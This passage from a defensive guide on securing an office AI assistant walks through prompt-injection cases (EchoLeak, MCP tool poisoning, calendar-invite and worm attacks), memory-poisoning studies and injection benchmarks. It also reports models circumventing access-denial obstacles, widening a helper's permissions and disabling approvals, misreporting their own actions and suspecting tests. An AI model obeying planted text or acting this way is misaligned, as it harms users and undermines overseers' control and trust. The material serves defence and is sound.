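Iyer and Babu also give each rating a score, with 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium one and 4 for a high one. They chose 4 so that one high-risk action would count more than two medium ones, though they say the exact number is not important. Reading mail scores 0. Sending, deleting and paying score 4 each, and so does the calendar, because outsiders can see its invitations. The total is 16. If the calendar tool could not invite guests, its rating would drop to medium and the total would fall to 13.

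The score is useful for comparing two versions of the same assistant, but it doesn't count what the assistant can read. An assistant that could read every contract in the firm would score no higher than one that could read nothing. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that rating tools individually leaves a related gap, because a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others.

### The lethal trifecta

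*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the best-known rule about combinations. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Two rows of Ruth's inventory supply all three. Reading mail gives the agent access to private data and exposes it to untrusted content, and sending mail lets it send data out.

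The calendar combines three risks on its own, because it holds the user's appointments, accepts text from outsiders and sends them invitations. Willison found the same combination in a set of tools for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Those tools could read public comments, access private projects and publish the results.

The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. An agent with no private data has nothing to leak. If the agent reads nothing that an outsider could have written, an attacker can't give it instructions. An agent with no outward channel may still obey the instruction and collect the data, but it can't send the data out. Willison lists fourteen cases of this kind of theft in commercial products between April 2023 and February 2025, starting with ChatGPT. Vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the outward channel, but they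 could do so only in products they controlled. A user who connects tools from several vendors can recreate the combination without any of the vendors knowing.

The trifecta addresses data theft, but an attacker may instead want to commit fraud or sabotage, which require only a stranger's text and a tool that can do harm. If Ruth's assistant had no private data and could see only incoming invoices written by the attacker, it could still pay them. If the firm instead blocked every outward channel, the assistant could still delete a year's correspondence.

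Removing the stranger's text would therefore stop planted instructions of every kind, including those aimed at fraud or deletion. But an assistant that pays invoices needs that ingredient more than the others. Mistakes would also remain, since the gym's waiting list lost a customer without any attacker.

*MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a later proposal, by Tim Kellogg, that covers these other harms. A tool is labelled red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it performs a critical action, meaning anything you would not want an attacker to trigger. The agent should avoid mixing the two colours. In Ruth's inventory, reading mail is red, sending, deleting and paying are blue, and the calendar is both. This labelling catches the fraudulent payment that the trifecta misses, but it also flags nearly everything useful that the assistant does. For example, Ruth wants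 it to read an invoice and then pay it, which is red followed by blue.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A list of an agent's tools may not include every way it can send data out. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's email and files. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of security flaws. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case.

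The attacker needed only to send the employee an email. Copilot could not send mail, so a list of its tools might have shown no way for data to leave. But its answers could contain images, which the employee's software fetched automatically when it displayed an answer. Hidden instructions in the email led Copilot to produce an answer containing an image, and the request for that image carried private data to the attacker. The attack got past Microsoft's detector for injected instructions, its filter on outside links and its restrictions on image sources.

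Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack exposed whatever Copilot had in its context. Copilot respects each employee's access rights, but heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out that the material an employee is allowed to see can itself be sensitive. The limit therefore protected other people's files but not the employee's own, as expected of a confused deputy.

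Security specialists call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open a link or approve anything. Advice to be careful with suspicious links would therefore not have helped. The malicious email had no effect until Copilot retrieved it while answering a question from the employee. A request for a summary of recent messages or for information about a project could trigger this.

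Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began stripping certain links and images from incoming outside content, and reportedly added options to stop Copilot from drawing on outside communications in some contexts. With those options on, Copilot may ignore an email that the employee needs.

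Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real targets. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also listed exploitation as "none" three days after publication. Victims could hardly have noticed an attack, since Reddy and Gujral note that an employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and that the answer did not mention the email. The finding therefore depends mostly on Microsoft, which ran the service and could look for traces far more easily than its customers could.

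In the same record, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated it 7.5 (high). Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high, but Microsoft also counted some loss of integrity and effects beyond the component that contained the flaw.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection led to concrete data theft in a production system. That claim is hard to reconcile with Willison's list of earlier demonstrations, and none of the accounts of EchoLeak reports an actual victim. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) treats it as an extended variant of attacks on a dozen other products. EchoLeak was new in that it did not require the employee to click.

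The case means that Ruth's inventory should also cover what the harness and the screen do with the assistant's output. If her mail program loads images or link previews from the assistant's answers, she should list that in the column for whom the assistant can reach.

### Tools as an entry point

A stranger's text can reach the model in a tool's description as well as in the content the tool reads. An outside supplier writes the description of any tool it provides, and the model receives that description as soon as Ruth makes a request, whether or not it ever calls the tool.

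Most such tools now come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have all adopted it, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. A supplier runs or distributes a small program called a server, which offers one or more tools, and the agent's harness connects to it. This makes it easy to combine a bank's tool with a calendar from one company and a travel service from another. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a malicious server looks the same to the agent as a legitimate one.

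The security company Invariant Labs reported that attackers could plant instructions in tool descriptions, a technique it named tool poisoning (Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025)). Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the attack on an agent connected to a trustworthy WhatsApp tool and to a second server that the researchers controlled. The second server offered a trivial tool with a harmless description. After the user approved the tool, the server replaced the description with a malicious one, and the software did not tell the user. The agent then sent the user's WhatsApp chat history to a number the researchers had chosen.

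The agent sent the data through the trustworthy WhatsApp tool, which the user had good reason to allow, without needing to call the malicious one. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, because the server only supplied text. The user got a request to confirm the message, but the way it appeared on screen made the problem easy to miss.

In another experiment, the researchers used no malicious server and sent the user an ordinary WhatsApp message containing instructions. The agent leaked the user's contacts. The researchers found this attack slightly harder to carry out, and suggested that models may be less likely to follow instructions in a tool's output than in its description. If so, instructions in a supplier's tool description are more likely to work than instructions in an email. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but it gives no success rate and used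 models and software from early 2025, so it doesn't show how often the attack works today.

The protocol includes labels that could fill in part of Ruth's inventory. A supplier can mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, as safe to repeat, or as dealing with the outside world. The "safe to repeat" label is important for payments because an agent that retries a payment after a lost connection may pay twice. If the supplier leaves the labels out, the harness is supposed to assume that the tool can change data, is destructive, is not safe to repeat, and deals with the outside world.

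But the supplier writes these labels too. On the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the standard's maintainers warn that a server can claim to be read-only and delete files anyway, and they tell developers to treat labels from untrusted servers as untrusted. They also explain that a label on a single tool can't fully show how risky it is, because a tool that searches email, for example, is safe or dangerous depending on what else the agent can use in the same session. When they posted this in March 2026, five proposals for further labels were open, including some meant to show when an agent had all three parts of the trifecta.

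Ruth can therefore start an inventory entry from a supplier's label, but she should not rely on the label alone. For each tool from outside the firm, she also needs to know who supplies it, who can change its description, and whether anything would alert her to a change. The protocol does not enforce these checks, and its specification leaves consent and tool safety to the developers of the software on either side. The US National Security Agency warned in May 2026 that adoption had outpaced the safeguards, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

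### The worst outcome of each pair

Once Ruth has completed the entry for each of the five tools, she can ask what an attacker could do with each of the ten possible pairs, or what harm a bad mistake could cause.

| Tools | Worst outcome | Could a stranger's text start it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail, send mail | The assistant forwards contracts and salary details to a stranger | Yes, in an email |
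| Read mail, delete mail | The assistant deletes the firm's correspondence | Yes, in an email |
| Read mail, keep calendar | The assistant copies confidential mail into an invitation to an outsider | Yes, in an email or an invitation |
| Read mail, pay invoice | The firm's money goes to a stranger's account | Yes, in an email |
| Send mail, keep calendar | The assistant sends Ruth's appointments to a stranger, or false messages to her clients | Yes, in an invitation |
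| Delete mail, keep calendar | The assistant deletes messages and cancels the meetings they concerned | Yes, in an invitation |
| Keep calendar, pay invoice | The firm's money goes to a stranger's account | Yes, in an invitation |
| Send mail, delete mail | A wrong message goes out and the firm's copy disappears | No, only a mistake |
| Send mail, pay invoice | The assistant pays the wrong supplier and assures the right one that the money is coming | No, only a mistake |
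| Delete mail, pay invoice | The assistant pays the wrong amount and deletes the invoice that would reveal it | No, only a mistake |

Seven of the ten pairs include the mailbox or the calendar, which give an outsider a way to reach the assistant. A calendar invitation could lead to a payment just as an email could. This is probably a surprise, since Ruth may have thought of the calendar as the harmless part of the assistant.

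The last column describes each pair as if the assistant had only those two tools. Her assistant has all five in one context window, so an email could set off any of the ten outcomes, and some attacks would use three tools. A thief could get the assistant to read an email, pay him and delete the bank's warning. Checking the tools one at a time would not reveal this kind of harm, which Chu describes as coming from a combination of actions that the agent had permission to take individually.

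The number of pairs grows faster than the number of tools. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so twenty tools make 190, and few offices will write out a worst case for each. Kellogg's colours are a reasonable shortcut at that size because they need only twenty labels, one for each tool. Ruth could then spend her time on the red and blue combinations that involve money, confidential files or anything she cannot undo.

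She would also have to review the list whenever she connects something new, for the reason Hardy gave about the compiler. Suppose a colleague's assistant can only send mail and pay invoices, and acts only on typed requests, so no stranger's text reaches it. The colleague then adds a currency converter from an unknown supplier. The converter can't move money or read mail, but its description goes into the same context window as the payment tool, and the supplier can rewrite that description.

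## Deciding what the agent remembers and how long it works alone

Ruth's inventory leaves out the assistant's own memory, which many assistants both read and change. Memory is information, such as a supplier's usual delivery day or Ruth's dislike of meetings before ten, that the harness stores after one task and gives back to the model in later ones. It saves her from repeating herself, but it also lets an email from March influence a payment in June.

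Memory also changes some answers in the table of pairs. An assistant that only sends mail and pays invoices can still be exposed to text from a stranger if it shares memory with an assistant that reads the mailbox.

### How one email becomes a standing instruction

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that could come from Ruth's office. An email falsely claims that the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. If an agent without memory believes the email, it may leak one invoice. An agent with memory may store the claim as a preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has left the context window.

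The memory system can store the false preference without anyone deciding to. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, the harness gives the memory system a record of each finished session, including the user's request, the model's messages, the tool calls and their results. The memory system turns this record into entries. Some systems extract short facts, some write linked notes, and some build a graph of people, things and their relations. When the next session starts, the system retrieves entries related to the new request, and the harness places them in the context window with the request. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction, so a stranger's email is stored along with Ruth's own words.

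A memory system that summarises may also alter the planted text, keeping an instruction but dropping the fact that it came from an email. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies the resulting weakness in agents, which retrieve entries without checking where they came from. This matters because style largely determines how models treat a passage, as Ye and colleagues found, and a stored preference has the style of the system's own notes about its user.

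An entry can also be copied into new entries. Suppose the assistant retrieves the false preference and forwards an invoice. The session record now shows the assistant forwarding an invoice to the address, and the memory system may store this as a second entry. Yang and colleagues call the survival of the original entry "persistence" and the appearance of the planted content in new or rewritten entries "propagation". Once propagation has begun, deleting the original entry no longer removes all the planted content.

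### Testing memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content into an agent's memory. To measure its later effects, Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of tasks in four settings: office work, travel, banking and the workplace messaging service Slack. At the start of each task, the context window held only the new request and whatever the memory system retrieved. The simulated attacker could add text to only one tool result, in one session. The researchers did not count harm in that session, so the attack could succeed only through memory. In 31 of the sequences, they first filled the memory with an average of 48 harmless conversations to see whether the planted text would get lost among them.

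They measured both the share of sequences in which the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once after the poisoned session and the share of all later tasks in which it did so. If the agent does what the attacker wanted in one in twenty of a sequence's later tasks, that sequence counts in full on the first measure and as 5% on the second. Ruth would care about the first measure for payments, where one failure is serious, and about the second for errors such as misfiled appointments.

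All five memory systems in the test were vulnerable, some much more than others. When a second model revised the planted text using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs, attack success rose by about 2% to 31%. A firm choosing between two assistants that run on the same model therefore has reason to ask how each one's memory works.

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how a planted memory entry affects an agent's choice of tools. They took 36 tools from each of two popular toolkits for building agents and gave each tool a safe version and a risky version. They then planted an instruction in memory that favoured the risky version, erased the conversation, and gave the agent ordinary tasks. With a clean memory or a harmless entry, none of the three models tested (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) used the risky tool.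 With the planted instruction, they used it in 97.2% to 100% of tasks.

Planted entries that changed the order of steps worked less often, in 52.8% to 69.4% of tasks. In the researchers' example, an agent skips an audit before a transfer. A list of permitted tools would not catch this, because every tool the agent uses is on the list.

The attacker in this experiment could write to memory by interacting with the agent directly, which is easier than getting an email stored. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) covers the harder route, in which a document, web page or code repository contains a made-up fact about the user. Assistants stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. When an assistant later retrieved the memory, it took the action the attacker intended in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

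The chance that a poisoned email affects a particular later task is the product of three probabilities: that the system stores the content, that it retrieves the entry for that task, and that the model acts on it. If these are 95%, 30% (an invented figure) and 60%, the chance is about 17%. Unlike an instruction confined to one session, a stored one can affect any later task until somebody removes it.

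### The promptware kill chain

Security specialists use the term "kill chain" for a list of the stages in an attack, which defenders can use to look for a stage to block. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, drew one up for attacks on applications that use language models. Schneier is one of the four authors. "Promptware" is their word for text, images or audio that make a model behave like malicious software. The chain has seven stages:

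1. Initial access: the planted instruction enters the context window, for example in an email.
2. Privilege escalation: the instruction gets the model to do something it would normally refuse. This is jailbreaking, done here by a stranger's text instead of by the user.
3. Reconnaissance: the instruction makes the model work out which files, tools and accounts it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instruction survives the end of the session.
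5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from a place the attacker controls, so the attacker can change the aim of the attack.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other programs, devices or people.
7. Actions on objective: the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as leaking a file or making a payment.

Attackers can skip or combine stages. An attacker who plants an instruction to do something the assistant does every day, such as paying an invoice, may not need privilege escalation. But command and control depends on persistence, because an attacker whose access ends with the session cannot send the assistant new instructions.

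Brodt and colleagues examined 36 documented studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and counted at least 21 that passed through four or more stages. Their figures by period add up to 22, with none of the 3 cases from 2023, 7 of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 since then. No case went beyond five stages, and only two showed command and control working through the model itself.

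Researchers have shown longer attacks each year, but this rise is weak evidence of how common such attacks are, because the authors picked prominent cases, many of them demonstrations. The authors also define persistence loosely. For example, they count it among the four stages of EchoLeak, the theft of data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, because the malicious email sat in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it.

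Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. In the weaker kind, retrieval-dependent persistence, the instruction stays in an email, document or calendar entry and takes effect only when a search brings it up. In retrieval-independent persistence, the instruction is in the agent's own memory, such as ChatGPT's "memories", which the application adds to every conversation. Many memory systems, including those that Yang and colleagues tested, fall between the two because they store the agent's own notes but retrieve only those that a search finds relevant.

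*The Promptware Kill Chain*, a shorter essay by the same four people (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), matches the attacks in two studies to the stages of the kill chain. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, researchers put an instruction in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the title entered the context window. The instruction delayed its tool call, and the assistant later opened the video-calling program Zoom and secretly streamed video of the user. The invitation provided initial access, and the attack persisted because the invitation stayed in the calendar. The step from the assistant to Zoom was lateral movement. The study did not show reconnaissance or command and control.

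The attack in *Here Comes the AI Worm* began with an email to someone who used an email assistant. The email used role-play to get the model to follow its instruction, and it stayed in the mailbox. When the user later asked for help drafting new messages, the assistant copied the instruction and private data into them. The user sent the messages, which then infected the recipients' assistants. This study did not show reconnaissance or command and control either.

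The missing reconnaissance stage is little reassurance, because Brodt and colleagues explain that an attacker who designs the text for a known application can settle the later steps in advance, leaving the agent nothing to discover. Ruth's assistant is a commercial product that an attacker could also buy. She has more control over persistence and lateral movement, because she can decide what the assistant keeps and to whom it can send things. Brodt and colleagues found fewer published defences against lateral movement than against the first two stages, and none against reconnaissance.

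### Harm with no attacker

An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody has planted text to mislead it. The Australian assistant took another gym customer off a waiting list and could not undo the removal, and guarding against strangers' messages would not have prevented this.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model behind Dots, covers several tests for this kind of harm. One set gave models office tasks involving email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be finished safely. Without special instructions on when to ask the user, GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. In the tests for destructive actions, Sol took one in 2.9% of cases and Astra took none. Unauthorised transactions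 were the most frequent failure for both models, at 38.0% for Sol and 6.8% for Astra. OpenAI made the tests hard on purpose, so these are not rates for everyday work, but they suggest that Ruth should worry more about an unwanted payment than about a deleted mailbox.

Another test checked whether the model stopped when it met an obstacle, such as a message denying access. Sol tried to get around the obstacle in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after it had finished training Astra, so the test could not have been part of that training. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI switched off outside safeguards that might have blocked many of the attempts. Even so, Astra's rate is high enough that an instruction not to take an action is a poor substitute for a tool that cannot perform it.

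OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees' coding work in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results once certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every action available in its chat, source-control and task-management connections, switched off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. The user would have ended up with an unsupervised agent that had much wider permissions than the limited automation they had agreed to.

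### When permissions change during a long job

Dots are meant to work for long periods and take on new tasks as they arrive. The user's wishes can change during that time, so permissions that were right at the start may no longer be right later. OpenAI tested this in two ways, separately from its tests of Dots against planted instructions.

In the first test, each episode contained one task, and something changed partway through, such as the withdrawal of a permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which a permission was explicitly changed. In the four failures, it was somewhat ambiguous what the agent was still allowed to do. These results are encouraging for users who state changes plainly, but less so for those who expect the agent to infer them. Even for explicit changes, the sample is small, since an agent that failed 16% of the time would still pass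 17 episodes in a row about once in twenty attempts.

The second test measured that inference. Each episode had a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final task, all in the same environment. The agent's authorisation often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the agent had to work out the limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI saw no severe breach, such as a serious exposure of data or a substantial loss. It did see moderate violations in 8.6% of samples with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% of those with ten. These included carrying information between unrelated tasks and editing a shared document.

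Longer sequences give the agent more chances to make an error, so some increase was likely. If each task carried the same independent chance of a violation, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 14% over twelve. The observed rate was higher, which may mean that old permissions and leftover information accumulate and make each new task riskier, though it could also be chance. Results for the longer sequences improved when OpenAI set the model's reasoning budget explicitly.

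In the test with warnings, the agent's time budget made little difference. OpenAI gave the model simulated budgets from four minutes to one year, and the model tried to get around the warning in 17.2% of runs with the shortest budget and 15.0% with the longest. OpenAI cautions that the model did less work in the one-year setting, which may explain the slightly lower figure. For Ruth, limiting the number of tasks in a session looks more useful than limiting the number of hours.

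Simulations may also make a model look safer than it is. In the replay of employees' work, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The difference in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded these cases, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

A new model is not guaranteed to improve on the last one either. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), tests reportedly found that the model could go further than its user had asked and then misreport its own actions. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves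 Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. A firm whose assistant updates automatically should therefore repeat its own checks whenever the model changes.

### Memory rules and their costs

Ruth can limit what the assistant keeps, how long it keeps it, and how much it does before starting again. Each limit makes the assistant somewhat less convenient for her and still leaves some route open to attack.

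| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | The assistant carries no notes from one task to the next | Ruth repeats her preferences every time | Planted text in the mailbox or calendar |
| Memory for one task only | Notes from one job cannot affect another | The next invoice run starts from nothing | A long job can go wrong until it ends |
| Memory with recorded sources | The harness can keep outsiders' claims away from payments | More software, and many useful entries count as untrusted | False claims from a trusted supplier's stolen mailbox |
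| Entries the user can see | Ruth can find and delete a false entry | Her time | Entries that look like ordinary preferences |
| Expiry dates | A false entry stops working eventually | True facts disappear too | Newer copies of the entry |
| Time limits | The assistant cannot continue for days unnoticed | Long jobs stop halfway | Harm that takes seconds |
| Fresh sessions | Old text and old permissions leave the context window | Ruth explains the background again | Anything in memory |

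Starting a fresh session gives little protection against entries planted in an agent's memory. Xu and colleagues erased the conversation before each of their main tests, and the planted entries still determined the choice of tool almost every time. A fresh session does help with scope violations like those in OpenAI's longer sequences, because permission for one task is no longer in the context window during the next. Ruth gets that benefit only if the agent's memory doesn't put the same material back in the window.

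A record of where a memory came from is reliable only if the harness writes it. The harness can record whether text came from Ruth's keyboard or the mail tool, whereas a model asked for the source afterwards could repeat a false claim in the text itself. If a note summarizes both Ruth's request and a supplier's email, the cautious choice is to treat the whole note as the supplier's. In an office where most work begins with an email, this will label much of the memory as untrusted. The assistant could still use those notes to draft replies but ignore them when choosing an account to pay.

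A memory entry derived from an earlier one should keep the earlier entry's expiry date. Otherwise, if a planted entry expires after thirty days and the assistant acts on it on day 29, the record of that action could last another thirty days. To apply this rule, the memory system must track which entries each new one came from.

Showing Ruth the entries is easy and useful, but it only works if she notices a false one. A planted preference about invoices may look just like something she once said. Brodt and colleagues discuss a stricter version, in which the user approves each write to long-term memory. They rate it as a moderate burden on the user and warn that people make mistakes when approving. An entry is easier to judge when it is written than months later, because Ruth can see which email the assistant has just read.

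The most drastic rule that Brodt and colleagues consider is to reset the system continually, so that nothing an attacker plants can persist. They judge that this would make the system much harder to use and require a lot of engineering work. Ruth can get much of the protection with less disruption and effort, because an office assistant needs to remember very little. She could write a short list of preferences herself and let the assistant read it but not change it. Supplier account numbers belong in the firm's own records, where the harness can check them, and each invoice run can start in a fresh session. The assistant would then no longer learn her habits by watching her work. She may want to keep that ability for scheduling, using a separate memory that the payment task can't access.

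For unattended work, a limit on tasks or actions is more useful than a limit on hours. An assistant could stop after making ten payments or spending a set amount, and wait for Ruth. OpenAI's Dots follow instructions on when to ask for approval, but a model can work around an instruction, so the harness should keep count. Ruth should also keep backups somewhere the assistant's login cannot reach.

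### Cleaning memory after a suspected compromise

Suppose Ruth finds that the assistant has been copying invoices to an address she does not know. She has to change its memory, because telling it to stop is not enough. When Xu and colleagues tested explicit corrections with the planted entry still in memory, all three models returned to the unwanted behaviour in every trial. The order of the steps for changing the memory also matters.

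1. Stop the assistant, including any scheduled or recurring work, and withdraw its credentials. Helpers that it created may still be running after she closes the conversation.

2. Save a copy of the memory, the session records and the tool logs before changing anything. Once she has erased the memory, she may be unable to find out where the false entry came from or what it led to.

3. Find the earliest session in which the behaviour appeared, then look further back for the session that stored the instruction. Yang and colleagues identified poisoned entries by comparing copies of the memory from before and after a session, and a firm that keeps dated backups can do the same. The two sessions may be weeks apart.

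4. Restore the memory from a copy made before the poisoned session, or erase it completely. Deleting the one suspicious entry is risky, because rewritten copies may not share any of its wording. If Ruth has no reliable date, she should erase everything and enter her preferences again by hand.

5. Remove the source from wherever the assistant could read it again. That includes the original email or invitation and anything the assistant wrote afterwards, such as drafts, sent messages, calendar entries and shared documents. Otherwise the next search of the mailbox could store the same instruction in the clean memory. Ruth should keep the saved copies out of the assistant's reach for the same reason.

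6. Compare the assistant's settings, connected tools and approval rules with the earlier inventory. A misled or overeager agent may have widened its own permissions, as Astra did for the hourly helper.

7. Go through the payments, messages and deletions since the poisoned session, using the bank's and mail service's own records. Ruth should warn anyone who received a message that might carry the instruction, since their assistants may have read it.

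8. Test the assistant in a fresh session with dummy invoices and no access to the bank. She should check which tools it calls and in what order, because a polite and correct final message can follow a wrong action.

If the assistant can run programs on a computer, cleaning its memory may not be enough. In several of the cases that Brodt and colleagues collected, the planted text led the agent to install ordinary malicious software, which then stayed connected to the attacker independently of the model. The firm would need to rebuild that computer from a clean copy, as it would any infected machine, before reconnecting the assistant.

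## Estimating how often a planted instruction will succeed

How much Ruth's firm should spend on preventing a compromise depends partly on how likely one is. OpenAI and Anthropic publish attack success rates for their models, but these range from zero to well over half, sometimes for the same model. VentureBeat reported an example from the February 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. On a graphical interface, where the model looks at a screen and clicks, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. When the attacker had 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards switched on.

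All of these numbers are accurate attack success rates for one model, but quoting only the first would make the model look more secure than quoting only the fourth.

### Reading an attack success rate

An attack's success rate can depend more on the surface, meaning the kind of work in which the agent meets the attack, than on the choice of model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports that attackers succeeded against the company's Mythos 5 in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in a web browser. The two tests used different attackers and scenarios, so the browser may not account for the whole gap, but the coding score would badly mislead a firm that wanted a browsing agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar split for GPT-5.6, which resisted direct injection well but did worse when attacks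 arrived through tools and outside content. Ruth's assistant is exposed to this second kind of attack whenever it opens the mail.

A success rate also depends on whether it counts tries or scenarios. Attackers got ten tries at Opus 5 in each of 129 browser scenarios, and 3.70% of all tries succeeded. At least one try succeeded in 11 scenarios, or 8.5%. The scenario figure is the better guide to fraud, since a thief needs only one payment to go through and can keep sending emails.

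The estimate also depends on the attacker used in the test. Some tests replay a fixed list of known attacks, which takes little effort and lets a developer compare models on identical material. But a model can learn to resist familiar attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones, so Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security. Adaptive testing, in which the attacker revises each attempt based on the result of the last, has broken many published defences. Anthropic's coding test fell between the two. It used Shade, an attacking program that had been refined on the same scenarios against earlier models, to attack the new ones. An attacker refined against Opus 5 itself might have succeeded more often.

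Tests without safeguards measure the model alone, while tests with them come closer to measuring the product, provided the customer's version has the same safeguards switched on. Ruth should want both results. If the model often follows planted instructions without safeguards but rarely does with them, the firm is relying on the safeguards, and someone should check that nobody can turn them off in the settings.

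Finally, Ruth should look at who ran the test. A developer knows its own system best, but it also decides which tests to run and how to present them. An outside tester has less reason to make the model look good and can keep the test material out of the developer's training data.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

The most widely shared test of indirect injection comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in which people attack AI models for prizes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. The contests collect jailbreaks as well as injections, so 2.8% is not an injection rate. Only 1,179 participants broke any model, and they averaged more than 130 successes each, so a success rate depends heavily on who is attacking.

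Gray Swan built its injection benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. The benchmark extends the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* with 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. In each scenario, the planted instruction is meant to cause irreversible harm, such as stolen private data or an unwanted payment. The version that Anthropic used contains 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked across several models, which makes them harder to resist than an average contest entry. The attacks are fixed, and people wrote them to beat older models.

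Against Opus 5 without added safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Meta's Muse Spark was the most robust model from another company, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within fifteen attempts. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna was 43.9% within fifteen. Anthropic tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had their own safeguards.

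OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks, which added material from an April 2026 contest. With safeguards on, the attack success rate within fifteen attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scores of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra do not show that Opus 5 is four times as safe, because the two models faced different sets of attacks. Sol was tested on both sets and scored 20.0% on the smaller and 27.0% on the larger, so the larger set was probably harder, although the two companies may also have run Sol differently. If Astra's score fell in the same proportion on the smaller set, it would be about 6%. Opus 5 would still be ahead, even though Astra had added safeguards and Opus 5 had none, but this correction is rough because it is based on a single model.

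Both companies have since released newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the older results may not apply to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found its new models less resistant to jailbreaks than earlier ones and adjusted their refusals in response. Jailbreaking is a different attack, but this decline is a reason to check resistance to injection again. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2 but has stricter safeguards against misuse, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards address what users ask for, not what a stranger's email can make the model do. Ruth should ask her supplier which model the assistant runs on and look up the injection results in that model's system card.

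### The developers' own tests

Anthropic also tested its models on three surfaces, using attackers it chose. The table below covers models that wrote out their reasoning before acting. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
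| Coding | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
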